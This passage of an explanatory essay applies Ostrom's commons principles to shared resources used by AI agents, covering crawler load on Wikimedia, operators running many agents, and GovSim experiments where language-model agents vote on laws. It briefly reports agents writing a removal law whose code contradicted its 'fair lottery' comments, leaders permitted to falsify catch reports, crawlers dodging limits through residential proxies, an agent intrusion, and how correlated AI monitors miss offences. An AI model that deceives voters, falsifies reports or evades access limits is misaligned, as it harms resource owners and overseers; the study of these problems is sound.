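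If the other four operators do the same, 30 agents get 1.67 units each. Every operator is back at 10 units and has paid to run five extra agents, much as Maine's fishers paid for extra traps. The resource is safe in this example because the total is fixed. If each agent had a fixed quota of 10 units instead, ten agents would take 100, which is all the fish in GovSim's lake.

The table shows how four remedies would change the example, and what they cost.

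| Remedy | Effect in the example | Privacy | Openness | Ease of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers tied to a person or firm | Reveal that one operator holds six places, but do not reduce its 30 units | Operators give up anonymity | Anonymous agents lose access | Each operator must register and prove who it is |
| Shares per operator | The operator draws 10, however many agents it runs | The same loss, because shares require identifiers | Anonymous agents lose access | Easy for one agent, with no gain from adding more |
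| Entry costs | Copies stop when one costs more than it brings in | Little loss | Anyone who can pay may enter | Hard for hobbyists and small groups |
| Probation | If new agents get a fifth of a full share, the operator draws 16.7 at first | Somebody must keep a record of each agent's conduct | Anyone may enter, with few rights | Slow |

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* favours making identifiable people or organisations accountable, with records of what their agents did and which models those agents ran on. It opens with an example from July 2026, when about 700 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The victim could tell whom to hold responsible from the name of the one firm that ran all the agents, and a list of 700 agent names would have been of little use.

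Allocating shares by operator fixes the example completely and gives a large organisation a reason to coordinate its own agents. Petrillo and Müller note in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that several teams at one company may download the same data without the company knowing. But equal shares may be unfair if an operator whose agents serve a million people gets no more than a hobbyist. A firm could also gain extra shares by registering subsidiaries as separate operators or renting strangers' identities. The institution therefore has to check who is behind each name and forbid members to lend or sell their places. Ostrom's evidence suggests that such a ban need not weaken an institution, since many long-lasting commons never allowed users to sell their rights.

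An entry fee avoids most of this checking, but a fee high enough to deter copying is hard on honest newcomers. In the example, the first copy raises the operator's draw from 10 to 16.7 units, so a monthly fee must exceed 6.7 units to deter it. An honest sixth operator would pay the same fee for a share of 8.3 units and lose four-fifths of it. The institution could charge only for second and later agents, but it would then need to know which agents have the same operator, which again requires identifiers.

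The fee can also take the form of work. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* proposes a journal for research agents whose operators earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them when they submit their own. An operator with six agents would owe six times as many reviews as an operator with one. According to the paper, operators might collude or write superficial reviews, and credits can shut out newcomers.

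*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes probation for new agents that help maintain a shared body of knowledge. Their votes have the minimum weight, they cannot review others' work, and their contributions go into a separate queue for closer checking. Maine's apprenticeship is similar, but it takes up years of a person's working life. An operator can put a hundred copies through probation at once, and the copies lose almost nothing by waiting. Their votes add up because the minimum weight is above zero. Johnson tested the protocol in a simulation of 100 agents and left a full analysis of attacks to later work, so probation is still unproven as a defense against copies.

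### Crawlers on open websites

Open websites already face operators who use many identities. Many of the visitors are crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically, often to collect training data for language models. Crawlers use up server capacity rather than the pages themselves. Petrillo and Müller of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, write that "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not".

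Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that demand for the Wikimedia Foundation's content has grown since the start of 2024, especially for its 144 million images, videos and other files. The foundation's bandwidth use has risen by 50% since then, largely because of bots, according to Petrillo and Müller. Bots account for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, so per page view they cause about three and a half times as much of that traffic as people do. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia stores at sites around the world, while crawlers also request obscure pages, and those requests have to go to a main data centre.

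Volunteer-run software projects have fewer resources to absorb such a load. The heise online article *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* reports that in January 2025 the Linux news site LWN.net compared its crawler traffic to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a site to make it unusable. LWN.net said the site had slowed down for everyone. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes many other open-source projects as struggling, including the development platform SourceHut.

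#### Boundaries that relied on honesty

The oldest boundary on the web is robots.txt, a file in which a site's operator asks crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages. Compliance is voluntary, and Petrillo and Müller report that some crawlers ignore the file and evade limits on how fast they may send requests. A survey of online collections by the Engelberg Center, a research centre on innovation law, found that robots.txt does not currently prevent bots from overwhelming the collections. Some institutions first noticed the bots when their collections went offline.

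Many of the collections then turned to firewalls, which reject requests based on internet address, country, or the name the visitor's software gives. A crawler can get around all three. Anyone can call a program "AIbot" or give it the name of an ordinary browser. A crawler can also use residential proxies, services that route its requests through the internet connections of private homes, so one operator looks like thousands of households.

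The volunteers behind OpenWrt, free software for internet routers, encountered this method in April 2025. Baptiste's message to the project's mailing list, *Wiki under heavy load by new wave of scrapers*, describes requests from a huge number of home addresses, mostly in Brazil. Some were labelled as coming from computers running Windows 98. He found the traffic extremely difficult to limit or block, and suspected but could not prove that AI companies were paying for it. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports similar traffic on Wikipedia in May and June, when a massive number of bots behaved like human readers to escape detection, and much of the extra traffic again came from Brazil.

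#### Wikimedia's limits of 2026

In March 2026 Wikimedia began to limit requests to its APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data, according to how clients identify themselves. About a third of requests came from clients that did not identify themselves, and Wikimedia promised higher limits to those that did, in an announcement reproduced in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). Wikimedia (2026) allows 500 requests an hour to a client identified only by an internet address, 1,000 to a browser that is not logged in, and 10,000 to a bot that logs in. Bots that the volunteers of any one wiki have approved get much higher limits, and companies that need large amounts of data can use a separate commercial service.

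These rules combine several of the remedies. Wikimedia enforces the limits per user, so running more bots from one account does not raise an operator's limit. A local community's approval of a bot is somewhat like admission to a harbour gang, although a rejected bot can still log in and make 10,000 requests an hour.

Rate limiting is weakest against anonymous visitors, because each internet address has its own limit of 500 requests an hour. Twenty addresses together match the limit for one logged-in bot, and an operator that rents 10,000 home addresses (residential proxies) could make 5 million requests an hour without exceeding the limit at any of them. The same problem arose in the example of the 50 units, with agents instead of addresses. The boundary is therefore likely to work on careless operators and on firms that want to be seen obeying the rules, but much less on operators that hide.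 *Dr Strangebot, or how I learned not to worry* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026), a talk at that year's Wikimedia hackathon, still described residential proxies as a new challenge for the engineers who keep the sites running.

The limits also caught some of the people they were meant to protect. Within days, a volunteer who had made over 100,000 edits a month for three years wrote that two of his tools had practically stopped working. Daniel Kinzler, a Wikimedia engineer, replied that the foundation did not want to break such tools but could not tell them apart from commercial scrapers. He advised that the tools make their users log in, or run on Wikimedia's own servers (Kinzler, 2026). Active editors who log in lose a little privacy, and whoever maintains the tool has some work to do. Readers in a country where looking up certain articles is dangerous would lose more by logging in, which is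 a good reason to keep allowing a small number of anonymous requests even though scrapers exploit this.

Keller (2026), in *Abundance vs. Scarcity*, objects that if sites start to charge crawlers for each page, large publishers can bargain for good terms and large AI companies can afford to pay, while small publishers, researchers and cultural institutions lose out. He does not blame non-profits that reluctantly restrict access because their bills are rising, but he would prefer to keep information open and tax the commercial use of AI, with the money going to those who produce the information. Such a tax might address the problem described in *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026), that a handful of wealthy firms profit from the work of Wikipedia's volunteers. However, Keller thinks the tax is a long way off, and a site with overloaded servers would still have to decide which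 requests to refuse.

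## Rules fitted to local conditions and made by those they bind

Ostrom's second principle is that rules should suit local conditions, and her third is that most of the people bound by the rules should be able to take part in changing them. The two go together because users often know the conditions best. The volunteer whose editing tools ran into Wikimedia's request limits, for example, knew how his tools differed from commercial scrapers, but he had no part in setting the limits.

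### A rota for fishing spots

The fishing rules of Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, show how much local knowledge a good rule can contain. Ostrom describes them in *Governing the Commons*. About a hundred fishers worked in Alanya, mostly in crews of two or three. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, and members of the local cooperative began to experiment with rules. They took more than ten years to settle on a system.

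Each September the fishers list everyone eligible to fish and every usable spot. They space the spots so that a net at one does not block the fish from reaching the next, and draw lots for starting places. Each boat moves one spot east every day from September to January, then one spot west every day until May, because the fish migrate along the coast and turn back in January. Every boat therefore gets its share of days at the best spots.

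Suppose three boats fish three spots that yield 30, 20 and 10 fish a day. Without a rule, two boats will share the best spot and catch 15 each, while the third will take the second-best and catch 20. No boat gains by moving to the worst spot, so it stays empty and the three boats catch 50 in total. Under the rota they catch all 60, an average of 20 each, and have no reason to fight over spots.

An official in the capital would not know where nets interfere with each other or when the fish change direction. Ostrom thought the government could have devised such rules only by sending staff to fish at Alanya for a long time. But the rota does not limit the total catch, and its benefits could disappear if the list of eligible fishers kept growing, as happened to the rotation in Sri Lanka. Ostrom classed Alanya's institution as fragile.

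### Rules on place, time and gear

Governments often prefer quotas, which limit how much each fisher may catch. A quota requires an estimate of how many fish there are, and somebody has to weigh the catch. Fishers can agree to leave a spawning ground alone in spring without knowing either number.

Quotas can also fail when the stock changes. Suppose a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each season double, as in GovSim. A quota of 45 tons is safe when the lake is full, since the sustainable yield is then 50 tons. Suppose disease then cuts the stock to 80 tons. The table compares the quota with limits on nets and seasons that let the fishers catch 45% of the current stock.

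| Season | Stock under a 45-ton quota | Stock under limits on nets and seasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 70 | 88 |
| 3 | 50 | 97 |
| 4 | 10 | 100 |

The quota and the gear limit allow the same catch from a full lake, but after the bad year the quota empties it. Officials could avoid this by revising the quota every season, if they had accurate figures in time. Limits on gear work only if a smaller stock means a smaller catch. It may not, because some fish crowd together as their numbers fall and stay easy to find, and fishers can buy better equipment.

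The case against quotas is weaker for computing capacity, because an operator can measure both the supply and each agent's use exactly. But a fixed limit that protects a server at its busiest hour still wastes capacity at night.

Too much restraint can also do harm. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated ten villagers who fish in a lake and starve if they do not catch enough. The lake can regrow at most 15 units per round in the harsh version and 45 in the rich one, or 1.5 and 4.5 per villager. When simple programs played the villagers, restrained groups lasted longest in the harsh version, but selfish groups outlasted them in the rich version because some restrained villagers starved while the lake was still well stocked. Smaller language models showed a similar pattern in the rich version.

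### Reasons for letting users make the rules

Alanya's fishers could write good rules because they knew the fishery. Users may also obey a rule more readily if they helped make it, since they understand its purpose and have heard their neighbours agree to it. And people who bear the burden of a rule have a claim to be heard when others make it, whether or not hearing them improves the results.

These reasons lead to different expectations about AI agents. If voting works by pooling information, a group should write better laws than one of its members would alone. If it works by making members more willing to comply, agents should obey a law more often when they voted for it than when it was imposed on them. If voting is justified by a right to be heard, it doesn't have to improve the outcome, but the agents, or the people they act for, must have interests that the votes express.

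### Agents that write their laws in code

Gregory Rehm of Meta has given agents the most complete version of collective choice so far. His *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* introduces GovSim-SelfGovern, a form of the GovSim fishery in which five agents make their own laws. Each round has five steps:

1. The agents choose their catches.
2. They discuss the state of the lake, and each may propose one law, written as a short program in the language Python.
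3. The simulation runs each proposal on a copy of the current situation. If a proposal breaks a basic constraint, for example by creating fish from nothing, its author sees the error and has two chances to repair it.
4. The agents vote. The ballot shows a one-sentence summary of each law and a preview of its immediate effects, and a majority enacts it.
5. Enacted laws run automatically in every later round until the agents amend or repeal them.

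A law can change catch limits, penalties, each agent's savings, a shared treasury, or who belongs to the group. Each agent needs 7 tons of fish a round. If its catch and savings together fall short, it starves and leaves the game for good.

Rehm tested eight models in three regimes, with five runs per model, and compared groups that could make laws and groups that could only talk. A run counted as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved.

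| Regime | Capacity of the lake | Sustainable yield | Need of five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 tons throughout | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | Falls to 65 tons | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 56 tons | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under duress, all five agents can survive if they save enough of the early surplus. Under fatal scarcity, the lake can eventually feed only four, since four agents need exactly 28 tons. The group must then remove a member, find resources outside the lake, or let someone starve.

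Laws appeared to help under abundance, but the evidence is weaker than the 22.5-point gain suggests. Rehm paired runs that had the same model and random seed. In 12 pairs only the group with laws succeeded, and in three only the group without them. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time (p = .035). But he made six such comparisons, and multiplying p by six to correct for that gives .211, well above the usual threshold of .05. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, accounts for four of the net nine extra successes. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, succeeding in one run of five instead of three.

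GPT-5.4 Mini's results show why a rule that works in one regime fails in another. Under abundance, it succeeded in every run, with or without laws. Its catch averaged exactly 70% of the sustainable yield, or 35 tons, so its five agents probably took 7 tons each. Under fatal scarcity, every run collapsed after seven rounds, with or without laws. If five agents keep taking 35 tons from a lake of 56, the stock falls to 42 in the next round and 14 in the one after. The agents could change the rules but did not adapt them to the shrinking lake.

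### Voting to remove a member

The agents often proposed laws that would have reduced demand on the lake, but they voted most of them down. Across the three regimes, they made 2,171 valid proposals and enacted 531. They passed 35% of the proposals that mainly limited catches and 23% of those that redistributed resources. They passed only 1.6% of proposals whose preview named an agent that the law would immediately remove.

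Many of the removal laws deserved to fail. Under fatal scarcity the lake could feed four of the five agents, yet 91 of the 118 laws that named victims were written to remove at least two members at once. One of the 91 passed. Its code comments described a fair lottery, but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. It removed four agents, including its author, and the last one survived to the end. Rehm counts this run as the only success under fatal scarcity, because exile does not count as starvation.

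Authors almost always wrote removal laws without naming anyone in the code. They often changed their minds when the preview showed whom the law would remove. Under fatal scarcity, authors voted for their own law 66% of the time if it would remove only others, and 19% if it would remove the author as well. These figures include the runs with a treasury described below.

To find out what made a removal law acceptable, Rehm took one law from an earlier run and put edited versions of it to the vote. In one version the removal took effect immediately, so the preview named the victim, and 8% of voters approved. In another the removal would happen only if the stock later fell to 10 tons, so the preview named nobody, and 55% approved. The voters had not overlooked the removal, since two-thirds of them mentioned it in their reasons when they saw the usual summary. A follow-up experiment varied the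 naming and the timing separately:

| | Removal takes effect at once | Removal waits for a future crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot names the victim | 9.3% approve | 33.0% approve |
| Ballot names nobody | 15.0% approve | 55.0% approve |

Timing had a larger effect than naming. Naming mattered mostly when the voter was the one to be removed. It cut approval of the voter's own future removal from 54% to 15%, but approval of another agent's removal fell only from 56% to 51%.

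Rehm concludes that the form of a choice influences these votes more than the agents' ethical beliefs do. But the deferred version is also a milder law, because the crisis may never come. In the simulation, a removal followed in only 24 of the 66 cases where agents enacted a deferred law, compared with 28 of the 31 where the preview had named a victim. Some voters may reasonably have accepted a small risk of removal but rejected a certain removal.

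Delay can also leave too few fish for the group to recover. Once the stock has fallen to 10 tons, the lake can feed only one agent for one round. Seven groups made their first removal in the first three rounds, and all seven succeeded. Of the six that first removed someone in the seventh round or later, only one succeeded. The groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with, but removal is also more likely to help while enough fish remain to breed.

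A sentence or two of instruction could change the votes even more. In a separate test under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time with no added note, 91% with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% with a note telling them to put their own survival first. Besides appealing to duty, the first note endorsed removal and promised that the community's survival would reward the sacrifice. Approval of removing another agent fell by 28 points with a note requiring a documented violation and a prior warning, but by only 10 points with a note warning that the removed agent would not survive long.

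### A treasury, more reasoning or a single rule-maker

Rehm also tried three changes under fatal scarcity, each in 40 runs. The success rate had been 2.5% with ordinary majority voting.

Starting each group with a treasury of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5%. The lake's eventual shortfall is 7 tons a round, so 100 units could cover it for the entire game, but the agents still had to pass laws to distribute the money. Eleven groups succeeded, and ten of them kept all five members. Groups seldom had to decide whom to remove because they had another way to feed everyone.

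Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, also raised success to 27.5%. All eleven successes involved removing members. The agents passed 62% of their proposals, compared with 24% without extended reasoning. But the groups that lasted 12 rounds had about 2.2 surviving members on average, compared with 4.3 in the treasury runs, although the lake could have fed four.

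In the third variant, one agent could enact any valid law without a vote. Six groups (15%) succeeded, compared with one under majority rule. This difference could be due to chance (p = .062). It also does not isolate the effect of voting, because the ruler enacted slightly fewer laws per run than the majority had, and no law could remove the ruler. Most groups failed even though the ruler passed every removal law that anyone proposed, so the agents' reluctance to vote for removals cannot fully explain the failures.

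### Norms that agents vote on

Gupta and colleagues let agents vote on norms that any of them could ignore, unlike the laws in GovSim-SelfGovern, which are enforced automatically. Nobody told the agents how their effort affected the lake. In each round, an agent chose how hard to fish, from 0 to 1, and whether to fine another villager 10 units. It then revised its personal strategy, proposed a community policy in a sentence or two, and voted on everyone's proposals. All the agents saw the winning policy in the next round.

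The first policies were often wrong. Early policies from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both set everyone's fishing effort at the maximum and described this as sustainable. By the tenth round DeepSeek-R1 had lowered the effort level to 0.6, and it later added a common pool to support poorer villagers. GPT-4o reached 0.6 only around the thirtieth round. Alanya's fishers also worked by trial and error, but they could withstand ten years of mistakes.

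Gupta and colleagues then switched off voting, imitation or both. With imitation on, agents could see how well others were doing and adopt their strategies. The table gives the average number of rounds before the first death or the collapse of the lake, across three models. The figure for the full system is calculated from the other averages, assuming each version had the same number of runs, as the reported statistics imply.

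| | With imitation | Without imitation |
|---|---|---|
| With voting | About 23.0 rounds | 27.1 rounds |
| Without voting | 17.6 rounds | 16.2 rounds |

Voting helped in both columns, while imitation added little by itself and seems to have reduced the benefit of voting. An agent that copies the richest villager may copy whoever is overfishing most. Groups that began with selfish strategies and voted without imitating lasted 38.2 rounds on average. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that imitation can be harmful in selfish groups, but their reported test compares these groups with all the groups that only voted, not with selfish groups that also imitated.

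The benefit also depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, about as long as the average group with neither mechanism, while the other two models' groups averaged 32.3.

Punishment was available in all four versions, so these figures do not show its effect. When the researchers disabled fines after round 15 in runs with the simple programs, cooperation declined and the fish ran out sooner.

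### Elected leaders

A vote can also choose a person instead of a rule. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. Each group had eight agents, including four candidates with assigned characters ranging from self-sacrificing to competitive. In each of six cycles, the candidates wrote policies and the other four agents elected one of them. The winner's policy guided the group, but each agent chose its own catch in private. Only the leader saw everyone's true catch, and it could report false figures. The fish multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3, so no fixed quota was sure to be safe.

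Across all models and settings, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish and lasted 128.6% longer than groups with no leader. They also caught 16.7% more fish than groups with a fixed leader.

| Leader | Total catch | Cycles survived, of 6 | Runs that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
| Fixed, aims for the group's good | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
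| Fixed, self-sacrificing | 182 | 5.2 | 80% |
| Fixed, puts itself first | 165 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |

The average for fixed leaders includes the competitive leader, under whom the lake collapsed almost immediately. Elected leaders beat that average because voters usually chose candidates who favoured the group, and competitive candidates often received no votes. But groups with a fixed leader who aimed for the group's good did better than groups with elected leaders, and also divided the catch more equally. The advantage of elections in this experiment was that they protected groups from a bad leader, which matters when nobody knows the candidates' characters in advance.

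Another problem with the comparison is that leaderless groups contained only neutral agents, while half the members of an elected group were candidates, many of them instructed to care about others. Those candidates took small catches themselves, which would help the lake last whoever won. When the prompts allowed lying and most candidates were self-interested, elected groups caught 122 units, only slightly more than the 118 caught by leaderless groups. Choosing a leader at random from the same candidates would isolate the effect of the vote.

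Elections may still be useful in larger groups. In a test with 20 GPT-4.1 agents, every leaderless group emptied the lake in the first cycle, while groups with elected leaders lasted an average of 5.6 of the six cycles.

### What a vote can do for AI agents

These experiments give little support to the idea that voting pools what agents know. In GovSim-SelfGovern, all five agents ran on the same model and could see the same figures for the lake, so they had much less to teach one another than Alanya's fishers did. Voters also missed some serious mistakes in the laws. One group passed a law that gave money to poor members without taking it from the treasury. Nobody was poor when the simulation tested the law, so the test found no error, but the simulation cancelled the payments whenever they came due. Voters saw a preview of each law's immediate effects and a summary by the same model that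 had written the law, but they did not see the code.

Voting did contribute some information in the election experiment. It picked out better leaders, since the candidates' policies revealed something about their characters. Agents with different tools, users or views of the resource might have more to contribute. For example, an agent that works overnight could report that a server has spare capacity at night.

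Almost no one has tested whether voting makes agents more compliant. GovSim-SelfGovern enforces its laws automatically, and by default the simulation takes back anything an agent catches above its limit. Gupta and colleagues found that groups lasted longer with a norm they had voted on, but they did not test the same norm without a vote. The benefit may have come from having any shared rule, just as the benefit of voting in the 2012 simulation may have come from more frequent decisions. A direct test would let some groups choose a catch limit, impose the same limits on other groups, leave the limits unenforced in both, and compare the catches.

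Whether agents have a claim to be heard is harder to assess by experiment. The agents in Rehm's study clearly voted differently when they were the ones at risk, which might suggest that they have interests to defend. But a short note raised their willingness to be removed from 2.5% to 91%, so it is unclear which of these votes, if any, reflects what an agent wants. Faulkner and colleagues found that other agents mentioned losing candidates in discussion about as often as winners. This indicates that the losers had a voice, but not necessarily that they had influence.

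When an agent works for a person, the claim to a say in the rules more plausibly belongs to that person, who loses a service if the group expels the agent. The group would then have to allot votes by person rather than by agent. With one vote per agent, an operator that ran three of the five agents on a lake could pass any rule, including one that removed the other two. People would also have to decide which rules agents cannot change by vote.

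## Monitoring: who watches and what it costs

GovSim automatically reports every agent's catch, so the agents don't have to monitor each other. In a village, somebody has to go and look, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Each of Hardin's ten herders loses 0.15 when one of them adds a cow. Suppose a herder can stop an extra cow by spending an afternoon, worth 0.3 to him, counting the herd. The count is worthwhile for the group, because the cow would have left it 0.5 worse off. But the herder who counts saves only his own 0.15, which leaves him 0.15 worse off than if he had stayed at home, so each herder would rather somebody else did it.

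This is the second-order free-rider problem, the temptation to leave the work of monitoring and punishing to others. Hiring a guard does not remove it, because each herder would rather the others paid the guard. Yet in the review by Cox and colleagues, two-thirds of the 63 communities with usable information had monitors.

### Ways to make watching worthwhile

Part of Ostrom's explanation in *Governing the Commons* is that some rules make watching a by-product of using the resource. Where farmers take timed turns at a canal, the farmer whose turn is ending would like a few more minutes of water. The next farmer is already waiting there, so he sees any overrun without extra effort, and he loses water if he lets it pass. Alanya's fishing rota worked similarly, since a crew that found another boat in its spot knew at once that someone had broken the rules.

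Other communities reward the people who watch. In Törbel, the official who enforced the winter rule could keep half the fines. Some Japanese villages treated patrolling the commons as a prestigious job for a young man. Patrolling also shows users whether others are obeying the rules, which matters to those who are willing to obey as long as most others do.

Rewards can tempt a guard to invent offences or take bribes. This is one reason Ostrom's fourth principle requires guards to be users or to answer to the users, who can dismiss a guard they pay.

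### The inspection game

Game theorists use the inspection game to analyse how cheating and watching affect each other. Suppose a farmer gains *g* by taking extra water and pays a fine *s* if a guard is watching. If the guard watches with probability *p*, cheating brings the farmer *g* − *p* × *s* on average. He is indifferent between cheating and obeying when *p* = *g*/*s*.

The guard spends *c* each time he watches and earns a reward *r* if he catches a farmer cheating. If farmers cheat at rate *q*, watching brings him *q* × *r* − *c* on average, so he is indifferent between watching and not watching when *q* = *c*/*r*.

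Suppose the extra water is worth 10 to a farmer and the fine for taking it is 40, while watching costs the guard 2 and a catch earns him 20. If he always watched, nobody would cheat and his watching would earn him nothing. But if he stopped, everyone would cheat, and he could make 18 by watching again. The only combination in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour is the guard watching 25% of the time (10/40) and farmers cheating 10% of the time (2/20).

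| Change | Guard watches | Farmers cheat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 10% |
| Fine doubled to 80, reward still 20 | 12.5% | 10% |
| Cost of watching halved to 1 | 25% | 5% |
| Fine doubled to 80, guard keeps half | 12.5% | 5% |

In the second row, doubling the fine halves the watching but, surprisingly, leaves the rate of cheating unchanged. The larger fine deters farmers at first. But the guard then finds fewer cheats, so watching no longer pays and he does less of it, until cheating is again worth the risk. In this model, the rate of cheating depends on what the guard spends and earns, so the fine affects it only if it changes his reward. It did in Törbel, where an official kept half of each fine. Under that rule, doubling the fine in the model raises the official's reward from 20 to 40, and cheating falls to 5%.

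The by-product rules lower the cost of watching. If the next farmer in line is at the canal anyway, watching might cost him only 0.2, and with the same reward the cheating rate falls to 1%.

The odd result also depends on the guard being free to decide each day whether to watch. Suppose instead that the users can make him watch one day in five, without announcing which days. A fine of 40 then costs a cheat 8 on average, less than the 10 he gains, while a fine of 60 costs him 12 and deters him. Larger fines therefore deter cheating when someone makes sure the guard keeps to his schedule.

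With the same numbers, a reward can easily fail. A farmer facing a fine of 40 would pay a bribe of anything less than 40 to avoid it, and a guard who earns 20 for reporting him would accept anything more than 20, so a bribe of 30 suits them both. If the fine rises to 80 and the reward stays at 20, any bribe between 20 and 80 would suit them both.

### Evidence from forests and wells

Real monitors may have motives that the model leaves out. In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi and Engel (2010) studied 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia. They used experiments to measure how many members of each group were conditional cooperators, people who contribute to a common effort if others do, and surveys to measure how much costly monitoring the members did. They then compared both measures with the state of the forest.

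Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, and monitoring was a key way these members enforced cooperation. This fits Ostrom's point about information. It also suggests that *r* in the inspection game need not be money, because some people care enough about others' cheating to spend their own time stopping it. However, members were not randomly assigned to groups, so something else about a village might explain both its share of conditional cooperators and its success in managing its forest.

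A later paper, Rustagi's *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*, narrows down the possible causes. It found effects among young broadleaf trees, which cattle like to eat, but not among conifers, which cattle avoid. The effect was largest in the species most vulnerable to browsing. Better soil or more rain would probably have helped the conifers too, so the pattern suggests that people were keeping cattle out. Rustagi attributes this to civic-minded members enforcing the rules, and concludes that a community needs both the rules and such members.

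Field trials that assign monitoring at random give stronger evidence. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports coordinated trials in six countries, with 400 communities assigned to monitoring and 347 to a comparison group.

| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
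|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water in cities | Pollution | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

According to Purohit's summary of the trials for the research network EGAP, each programme trained local monitors and paid them to report monthly or quarterly for at least a year. Citizens then received the findings through flyers or meetings. The researchers measured results physically where they could, for example by forest loss, water pollutants or the wells' electricity use.

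Slough and colleagues found that monitoring reduced use of the resource and raised users' satisfaction and knowledge, all by "modest amounts". The effects were largest where overuse had been worst. In five of the six countries, at least 80% of the communities assigned to monitoring carried it out in every quarter. Willingness to protect the resource showed no consistent change, rising in Liberia and falling in Peru.

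Brazil was the exception on uptake. Purohit notes that the organisations running the programme there had a weaker local presence and that the measuring devices did not work in every community. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* adds that communities were less likely to monitor where their leaders or residents found it difficult to coordinate. The second-order problem can therefore prevent monitoring from starting even when communities have outside help.

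These trials are the best evidence that monitoring causes improvement, and they partly answer the objection that healthy forests may attract guards. But outside funders paid for the monitoring, so the trials did not test whether villagers would have paid for it themselves or would continue it after the funding ended. The trials also combined monitoring with training, meetings and published data. The common programme included no new fines, so people may have cut back partly because they learned how depleted the resource was.

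### Logs and their interpretation

Software can record every request an agent sends, every file it opens and every message it writes, for almost nothing. In the inspection game this looks like a very small *c*, which should mean very little cheating, but only if whoever checks the records can recognise an offence. Wikimedia had records of the requests to its servers and still could not tell a volunteer's editing tools from a commercial scraper.

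Monitoring is harder when offences are rare. Suppose agents on a shared cluster take 10,000 actions a day, of which ten break a rule. An automatic monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 100 actions. At five minutes per flag, someone needs about nine hours a day to find the nine real offences among the 109 flags, even if logging the actions takes no human time.

Another language model could do the sorting, and agents could also watch one another, but any monitor has to be accountable to someone. A firm that supplies both the agents and the monitor is like the local authorities who paid the guards in the less successful of the two Nepalese forests, because other users of the resource cannot dismiss a monitor that ignores violations by the firm's own agents. Those users would need access to the logs or a monitor of their own.

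### Reputation among language-model agents

Reputation can let agents monitor each other as a by-product of doing business, much as irrigators do when they take turns at a canal. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren and colleagues built a system of this kind for 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner, gives it a score from −1 to 1, and decides whether to deal with it again. It also assesses its own reputation. An agent that is especially pleased or displeased with its partner may tell others, who can revise their opinions of the partner and cut their links to it.

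The agents played three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players got 3 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner nothing. In the second game, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, one agent invested money with another, which could keep or break its promise about how to divide the proceeds. The table shows the average cooperation rate over the last five rounds, across five runs.

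| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Stored reputations accounted for most of the difference. Gossip added only two to four points, about the size of the reported margins of error. About 90% of the gossip was positive, whereas people tend to gossip more about bad behaviour. Gossip that is mostly praise is a weak form of monitoring because it does little to warn anyone about a cheat. The agents relied on what they had seen for themselves.

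None of the three games involves a common-pool resource, and a fishery would be a harder test of reputation. An agent that nobody trusts has no one to exploit in the investment game, but in a fishery it can keep fishing unless the others can fine it or exclude it. Ren and colleagues' agents also learned what a partner had done without having to pay for the information. In the election experiment by Faulkner and colleagues, reputations would have depended on catch reports that the leader could falsify. Reputation also fails if operators can rename their agents.

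### Monitors that make the same mistakes

If one monitor is unreliable, an institution can use several, which works well when their mistakes are independent. If three such monitors each miss a fifth of all offences, only 0.8% of offences will escape all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the three are copies that always make the same mistakes, 20% will escape, the same as with one monitor. If the copies give identical answers in half of all cases and independent answers in the rest, 10.4% will escape, 13 times the rate for independent monitors.

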